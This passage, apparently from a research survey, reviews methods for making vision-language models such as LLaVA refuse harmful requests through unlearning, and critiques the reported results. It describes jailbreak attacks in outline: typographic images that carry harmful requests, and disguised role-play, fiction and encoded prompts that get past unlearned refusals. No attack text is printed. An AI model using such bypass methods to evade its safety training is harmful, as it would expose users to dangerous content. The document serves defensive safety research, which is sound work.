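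These results support the idea that unlearning generalises better than SFT, but they don't apply directly to textual unlearning. Chen and colleagues trained on image-text pairs, and they attribute the improvement to the absence of refusal labels. Without those labels, their models mostly gave irrelevant answers. The RMU model did so for 93.96% of the harmful queries and refused only 4.75%. Textual unlearning does train on a fixed refusal, through L_refuse, so it could learn the same kind of shortcut as SFT. That shortcut could be style, because the harmless training examples all come from TruthfulQA and are written differently from the harmful requests.

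### The loss of general ability

Hu and colleagues tested their models on four sets of questions about pictures. MME has yes-or-no questions, MMMU and MMStar have mainly or entirely multiple-choice questions, and MM-Vet has open-ended questions, with answers graded by a GPT model. The MME score in the table is the sum of its two parts.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MME | MMMU | MMStar | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
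| Original | 1866 | 36.44 | 33.74 | 29.82 |
| Textual unlearning | 0 | 24.22 | 17.83 | 0 |
| Text-only Safe Unlearning | 1749 | 35.11 | 33.09 | 26.74 |
| Text-only SFT | 1628 | 33.89 | 33.68 | 30.64 |
| Multimodal SFT | 1809 | 36.44 | 34.46 | 25.77 |
| Multimodal DPO | 1445 | 35.67 | 30.83 | 27.43 |

The unlearned model scored 17.83% on MMStar, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it often failed to give a usable answer. According to a footnote, it produced repetitive output, especially on MME and MM-Vet. Models trained on text with SFT or Safe Unlearning kept most of their ability, so text-only training alone does not explain the loss.

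The collapse also casts doubt on the unlearned model's safety rate of 95.18%. Llama Guard would probably label a string of repeated words as safe, and the researchers do not report how many of the safe answers were refusals. Safe Unlearning provides better evidence that unlearning on text can protect a working model. Its safety rate was 97.14% on the plain requests and 91.79% on the jailbreaks.

The first preprint, *VLSBench* by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), does not report the collapse. It has no row for a collapsed model, and its "Textual-Unlearning" row contains the same scores that the published version assigns to Safe Unlearning. Someone who read only the preprint would conclude that textual unlearning preserved the model's ability.

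Chakraborty and colleagues had found no loss on VQA-v2. The choice of test can't account for the disagreement, because a model that fails every yes-or-no question would hardly keep its accuracy on questions with one-word answers. The training settings differed a great deal:

| Setting | 2024 experiments | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | low-rank corrections, about 17 million parameters | all parameters |
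| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00002 |
| Length | 1,000 steps of two examples | three passes over the data |
| Loss weights | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 |

The rerun's learning rate is 15 times lower, but developers usually choose lower rates when they train all the weights, so this does not make the training milder. Full training also lets the model move much further from the original, and because the ascent term is unbounded, the loss can keep falling as it does. Over three passes, the model trains again on harmful answers it has already unlearned, and ascent keeps making them less likely. In the 2024 runs, the small corrections and the short schedule limited the damage. On the TruthfulQA test, the share of distinct tokens in the unlearned model's answers rose from 0.75 to 0.88. Repetition would have lowered that share, although shorter answers could also have raised it.

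This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither group varied one setting at a time. It is consistent with Chen and colleagues' experience with the other unlearning losses. They found that applying unlearning objectives directly to VLMs often made training unstable or caused the model to collapse, so they added an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless image-text examples. The KL term in textual unlearning, by contrast, is computed only on written questions.

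Safe Unlearning avoids the collapse by another route. It keeps the aims of refusing harmful prompts and preserving normal behaviour, but replaces open-ended ascent with a bounded loss of the NPO type. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, that loss is

ℓ = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · r), with r = log(π/π₀)

Here π is the probability that the current model gives the harmful answer, π₀ is the original model's probability, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its slope with respect to r is 2σ(βr), which equals 1 at the start, when the two models agree. With β at 0.1, the slope falls to about 0.013 once the log-probability of the whole answer has dropped by 50, an average of 0.5 per token in a 100-token answer. Gradient ascent keeps a slope of 1 throughout. The bounded loss therefore has little further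 effect on an answer the model has already unlearned, and the refusal and preservation terms mostly determine further training.

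## Where the effect transfers and where it fails

Balaji and colleagues applied the 2024 unlearning recipe to three models that connect images to the language model in different ways. LLaVA-1.5-7B uses a projector that places image vectors next to the words of the prompt, InstructBLIP-7B uses a 32-vector Q-Former, and IDEFICS-9B uses gated cross-attention throughout the language model. All three language models belong to the LLaMA family, but the image encoders and original training data also differ, so the connector is only one possible reason for a difference in results.

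The researchers trained one copy of each model on harmful text from PKU-SafeRLHF and another on image-text attacks from JailbreakV, changing only the language model in both cases. They then tested each copy in the other modality, using FigStep's 500 typographic attacks for the text-trained copies and 72 typed questions on 12 harmful topics for the image-trained copies. The questions came in six styles, including direct requests, academic questions and scenes for a novel.

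The table gives the ASR in per cent, with the Llama Guard score before the slash and the target-string score after it.

| Model | FigStep, original | FigStep, after text training | Typed questions, original | Typed questions, after image training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.8 / 85.6 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 36.1 / 73.6 | 13.9 / 40.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4 / 96.6 | 0.0 / 4.4 | 15.3 / 95.2 | 2.8 / 3.1 |
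| IDEFICS | 0.3 / 92.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 31.9 / 100 | 9.7 / 31.9 |

### From text to images, and back

Text training reduced both measures on FigStep to below 5% in all three models. This agrees with the human ratings from 2024 and extends the effect to a third kind of connector. The evidence is weakest for IDEFICS. It learned to refuse, but Llama Guard flagged almost none of its answers as harmful even before unlearning, so there may have been little harmful output to reduce.

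The low target-string scores also rule out repetitive nonsense, a worry raised by the rerun by Hu and colleagues, because nonsense contains no refusal phrase and would have counted as a successful attack. But the researchers did not test whether the text-trained copies could still answer ordinary questions about pictures. Their only utility test for these copies was TruthfulQA, where the original models scored only 3.0% to 10.5%, too low for the test to reveal much damage.

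Image training transferred less well. The image-trained copies refused more than 99% of the JailbreakV attacks, but LLaVA still failed to refuse 40.3% of the typed questions, IDEFICS 31.9% and InstructBLIP 3.1%. Balaji and colleagues attribute the difference to the connectors. In their account, InstructBLIP's narrow bottleneck links the two modalities closely, while LLaVA's separate image vectors let the language model process images and text differently. IDEFICS also links them, but across so many layers that the training signal weakens.

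The account of IDEFICS depends on an unstable result. In a later experiment, the researchers trained the language model on the same kind of data with the same settings, and IDEFICS's target-string ASR on the typed questions was 4.2%, compared with 31.9% earlier. LLaVA and InstructBLIP changed much less, to 44.4% and 2.8%. The gap between those two models looks real, although each model had only two runs, but IDEFICS could be grouped with either.

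The comparison between the two directions is also uneven. FigStep repeats one format with plainly worded requests, while the typed questions vary widely, and a model could answer some of the academic ones harmlessly. The "image" training also included a lot of text, since most of JailbreakV consists of written jailbreaks with a picture attached. LLaVA may have learned to refuse when it saw a picture or an elaborate jailbreak prompt, but not when it saw a short typed question on the same topic.

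### What changes inside the model

To find out which component produces the effect, Balaji and colleagues repeated the image training on the image encoder alone, the connector alone, the language model alone, and the connector and language model together. Only the runs that changed the language model reduced the ASR on typed questions. In LLaVA, a typed question without a picture never passes through the encoder or the connector, so training either one alone cannot affect the answer, and LLaVA's target-string ASR stayed at exactly 73.6% in both runs.

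Training the connector along with the language model had mixed effects. It lowered LLaVA's ASR on typed questions from 44.4% to 26.4% but raised IDEFICS's from 4.2% to 36.1%. Unlearning failed in InstructBLIP, which had a target-string ASR of 88.5% on JailbreakV itself, although the paper describes this result as the same as that of training the language model alone. Leaving the connector frozen, as the 2024 recipe does, therefore seems safer.

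The researchers also compared the internal activations of each model before and after unlearning, using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the activations of the original and unlearned models for the same inputs, with the average subtracted, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A CKA of 1 means the inputs keep the same pattern of similarities to one another. In most cases, stronger transfer went with a larger change in the activations for the untrained modality. The exception was LLaVA after text training, whose CKA for harmful images stayed at 0.95 although its target-string ASR on FigStep fell from 86% to 1%.

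Balaji and colleagues infer that unlearning changed LLaVA's decision near the output and left its representation of the images mostly intact. This is plausible, and it suggests that the model still contains the information it no longer outputs. However, CKA subtracts the average, so the score would stay at 1 if unlearning shifted the representation of every harmful image by the same amount in the same direction. Such a shift could be enough to turn answers into refusals. The score is therefore good evidence that unlearning did not thoroughly reorganise the model's representations, but it is not evidence against a uniform shift.

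Image inputs themselves cause a shift of this kind. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues used 1,110 harmful written questions, each paired with a harmless photograph, to test VLMs with ordinary safety training. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.91% of the questions alone, 61.53% with the photographs and 56.87% with a blank image. The harm was always in the text, so visual leakage helps here by isolating the effect of adding a picture. The model's internal states at the last token of the prompt formed separate clusters for inputs with and without a picture.

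The researchers then corrected the states while the model was running:

h* = h + α(h_text − h_blank)

Here h is the state for the full input, h_text the state for the question alone, h_blank the state for the question with an uninformative image, and α the strength of the correction. The unsafe rate fell to 3.15% with a separate correction for each question and to 5.41% with one shared direction for all questions. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a test of school science, dropped by about two points. Undoing the shift restored most of the refusals, so the shift is probably a cause of the weaker safety and not just a by-product of adding an image.

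Ordinary safety training thus transfers poorly to the region where image inputs lie, yet textual unlearning worked on FigStep. Unlearning may make the model refuse at a much weaker danger signal, so that what remains of the signal after the shift is still enough, which would explain both results. If so, protection should fail when an attacker weakens the signal further, for example by disguising the request. The model should also refuse harmless inputs more often, but the researchers did not measure this.

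### A more varied set of typographic images

Balaji and colleagues made their own typographic images in 11 styles, including role-play, fiction, foreign languages, altered spelling and encoded text. They used these images to test the same text-trained copies that had done so well on FigStep.

| After text training | FigStep | Varied images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 16.3 / 69.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.0 / 4.4 | 19.2 / 57.7 |
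| IDEFICS | 0.0 / 0.0 | 39.4 / 64.4 |

The results in the two columns are compatible. FigStep prints a blunt harmful request in the picture, and once the model has read it, the request resembles the direct questions in the training text. The new images change the wording as well as the appearance. A model that refuses blunt requests might fail to refuse a disguised one even if the user typed it. The researchers did not test typed versions of the same requests, so the failure could come from the image, the wording or both.

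They describe the result as recovering most of the unlearned behaviours, but the experiment can't show this. They give no score for the original models on these images, so it is unclear how much unlearning had suppressed. The target-string scores also include any irrelevant replies from a model that could not decode a scrambled sentence.

The paper also reports a test size of 90 images, which doesn't match its results for the varied images. Of those six percentages, only 64.4% corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 90. All six fit a total of 104, where 69.2% is 72 answers and 16.3% is 17.

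Llama Guard 4's lower figures are not a reliable lower or upper bound on the ASR. Three annotators each labelled 250 answers from the safety tests, 175 of them shared, without knowing which model or stage of training had produced them. They agreed well on whether an answer was safe (Fleiss' kappa of 0.77). By their labels, unlearning reduced the ASR by 36 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 missed 49% of the answers they judged unsafe. It missed 74% of the unsafe answers from unlearned models, because those answers often complied only partly or subtly. String matching missed 28% of the unsafe answers, but about 31% of the answers it counted as successful attacks were not unsafe by the annotators' labels.

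If Llama Guard missed 74% of harmful answers, LLaVA's 16.3% on the varied images would become roughly 63%, close to its target-string ASR. The same correction would put IDEFICS above 100%, so the miss rate must differ between tests and models, and no single factor can correct all the scores. The FigStep result would hold even if Llama Guard caught only a quarter of the harmful answers, because LLaVA's 0.4% would rise to less than 2%.

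### CrossInf, a repair that trains fewer weights

Balaji and colleagues propose to improve transfer by training only those parts of the language model that matter in both modalities. They call the method CrossInf. It treats each adapted weight matrix in each layer as a separate block, such as the query projection in layer 15, and works as follows:

1. Compute gradients for 100 harmful examples in the training modality and for 50 examples in the other modality.
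2. Reduce each example's gradient in a block to two numbers, the sizes of the gradients for the two thin matrices that make up the correction.
3. Combine these numbers into an influence score for the block.
4. Run the usual unlearning on the highest-scoring blocks and freeze the rest.

For block b, the score S comes from

IF = −G_cross · C⁻¹ · G_fᵀ  S = Σ |IF|

G_f holds the numbers for the training modality, and G_cross holds those for the other modality. C measures how the numbers in G_f vary together, with a small constant added so that it can be inverted. The method uses examples from the other modality only to choose blocks, not to train them. Scoring takes 75 to 108 seconds, or 3.8% to 8.7% of the training time.

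The score shows where both modalities produce large gradients, but not whether those gradients point in the same direction, because step 2 keeps only their sizes. A block could score highly even if unlearning in one modality worked against safety in the other. The paper also doesn't compare the selected blocks with an equal number of randomly chosen ones, so the gains could come simply from training fewer weights.

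After image training with CrossInf, Llama Guard ASR on the typed questions fell from 13.9% to 1.4% for LLaVA (from ten answers to one) and to zero for the other two models. LLaVA's target-string ASR rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%. The researchers explain that LLaVA often avoided the question without a standard refusal, and they give examples in which its output repeats the question or a statement of confusion up to 12 times. Such answers don't help an attacker, but they are signs of a damaged model. LLaVA's accuracy on VQA-v2 stayed at 74.4%, but the short answers in that test would hardly reveal such repetition.

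For the varied typographic images, the headline results use whichever share of blocks gave the lowest target-string ASR on those same images. The last column shows the shares the researchers used in their other experiments.

| After text training | All blocks | CrossInf, best share for these images | CrossInf, share used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 16.3 / 69.2 | 0.0 / 47.1 (30%) | 0.0 / 62.5 (50%) |
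| InstructBLIP | 19.2 / 57.7 | 0.0 / 13.5 (10%) | 0.0 / 63.5 (30%) |
| IDEFICS | 39.4 / 64.4 | 0.0 / 3.8 (50%) | 0.0 / 22.1 (30%) |

At the shares used elsewhere, target-string ASR improves clearly only for IDEFICS, and InstructBLIP does worse than with plain unlearning. Llama Guard's scores of zero are more encouraging, but it misses some harmful answers. If it misses each one independently with 74% probability, it would miss all of a set of ten about 5% of the time, so a score of zero is compatible with several harmful answers among the 104. CrossInf probably reduces harmful output, but these results do not show that it makes the models refuse more reliably.

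### Stopping a behaviour and removing a fact

A model can stop giving harmful instructions either by losing the information or by keeping it and responding differently to the request. Textual unlearning directly trains the different response through its refusal term, and the evidence from LLaVA's activations suggests that little else changed. This may be enough protection against ordinary users, but someone who finds a request that the model does not recognise as harmful could still obtain the information.

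Unlearning can make a model refuse a question because of its wording, regardless of the picture. In *SafeEraser*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran the control missing from the 2024 experiments, although on models that had unlearned from image-text pairs. They paired harmful questions from training with harmless pictures. After unlearning with any of four standard methods, LLaVA-1.5 failed to answer between 98.6% and 100% of these pairs. The original models answered all of them. The researchers conclude that the models had forgotten the prompts rather than the harmful knowledge.

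One of the four methods trains only on refusals and normal answers, without gradient ascent. It left LLaVA-1.5-7B's average on standard picture benchmarks almost unchanged, at 63.7% compared with 64.4% before, but the model refused all the harmless pairs. An ordinary utility test would not have revealed this problem. Adding training on the same questions with harmless pictures reduced refusals to 30.3%, while the ASR on unseen harmful pairs stayed at 0.2%. However, this remedy needs image-text data, which textual unlearning is meant to avoid.

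Unlearning works differently for facts than for harmful requests. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 250 entities, such as people, landmarks and films, that the tested models could recognise by name and by picture. They collected facts about each from Wikidata and wrote every question twice, once with the name and once with a picture and a phrase such as "the person in the image". They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to forget the facts, either from text alone or from image-text pairs, and measured how often it still answered correctly, using different pictures for training and testing.

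The table gives that accuracy in per cent when all weights were open to training. Lower scores mean more forgetting.

| Method | Text training, text questions | Text training, image questions | Image-text training, image questions | Image-text training, text questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 74.2 | 52.4 | 66.8 |
| DPO | 58.9 | 75.8 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
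| NPO | 49.8 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
| Refusal training | 52.9 | 72.6 | 48.8 | 64.3 |

Text-only NPO, the strongest method, cut accuracy on text questions by 35 points and on image questions by less than 12. Image-text training transferred better, cutting accuracy by 37 points on image questions and 22 on text questions. Low-rank training gave weaker forgetting but the same asymmetry, as did the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. Forgetting was partial even in text. After text-only NPO, the model still answered 55.6% of the reworded questions and 53.1% of those whose answer depended on a second fact.

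Balaji and colleagues found the reverse, with text training transferring better than image training. The choice of loss does not explain the difference, since even training the model to say that it didn't know transferred poorly from text to images. What the model is trained to unlearn probably matters more. Harmful requests form a broad category that a safety-trained model already represents to some extent, and one change in how it treats the category can cover many inputs. Assorted facts about 250 people, landmarks, films and other entities share no such category. The model has to stop answering about some entities while still answering about others, and training that weakens the link from a name to a fact may leave the link from a picture to that fact intact.

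In *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure when Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B labelled memes as hateful or harmful. They fine-tuned the models on the full set of memes, then used text alone to unlearn the labels for selected groups. The models often gave the correct labels again when given the pictures.

The proposed remedy prepares the model before any unlearning request. An inner loop applies four steps of text-only unlearning to the language model. An outer loop returns the result to the full VLM, tests it on memes with pictures, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next round of text-only unlearning transfers better. This preparation needs images, but later unlearning needs only text. For InternVL3 on the Hateful Memes dataset, accuracy on the target memes fell to 5.82% with text alone and 18.20% with pictures, while accuracy on the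 remaining training memes with pictures was 83.40%.

The reported advantage over other methods is less certain for Qwen2.5-VL. On Hateful Memes, the competing methods' scores all match scores that an appendix attributes to unlearning the image-side components, so at least one set of scores must be mislabelled. The low accuracies are also weak evidence of forgetting. Hateful Memes has two labels, so a model that had lost the relevant knowledge could still guess right half the time. At 5.82% accuracy, the model must usually give the opposite label or no valid label, which is a trained response to those memes and may depend on still recognising them.
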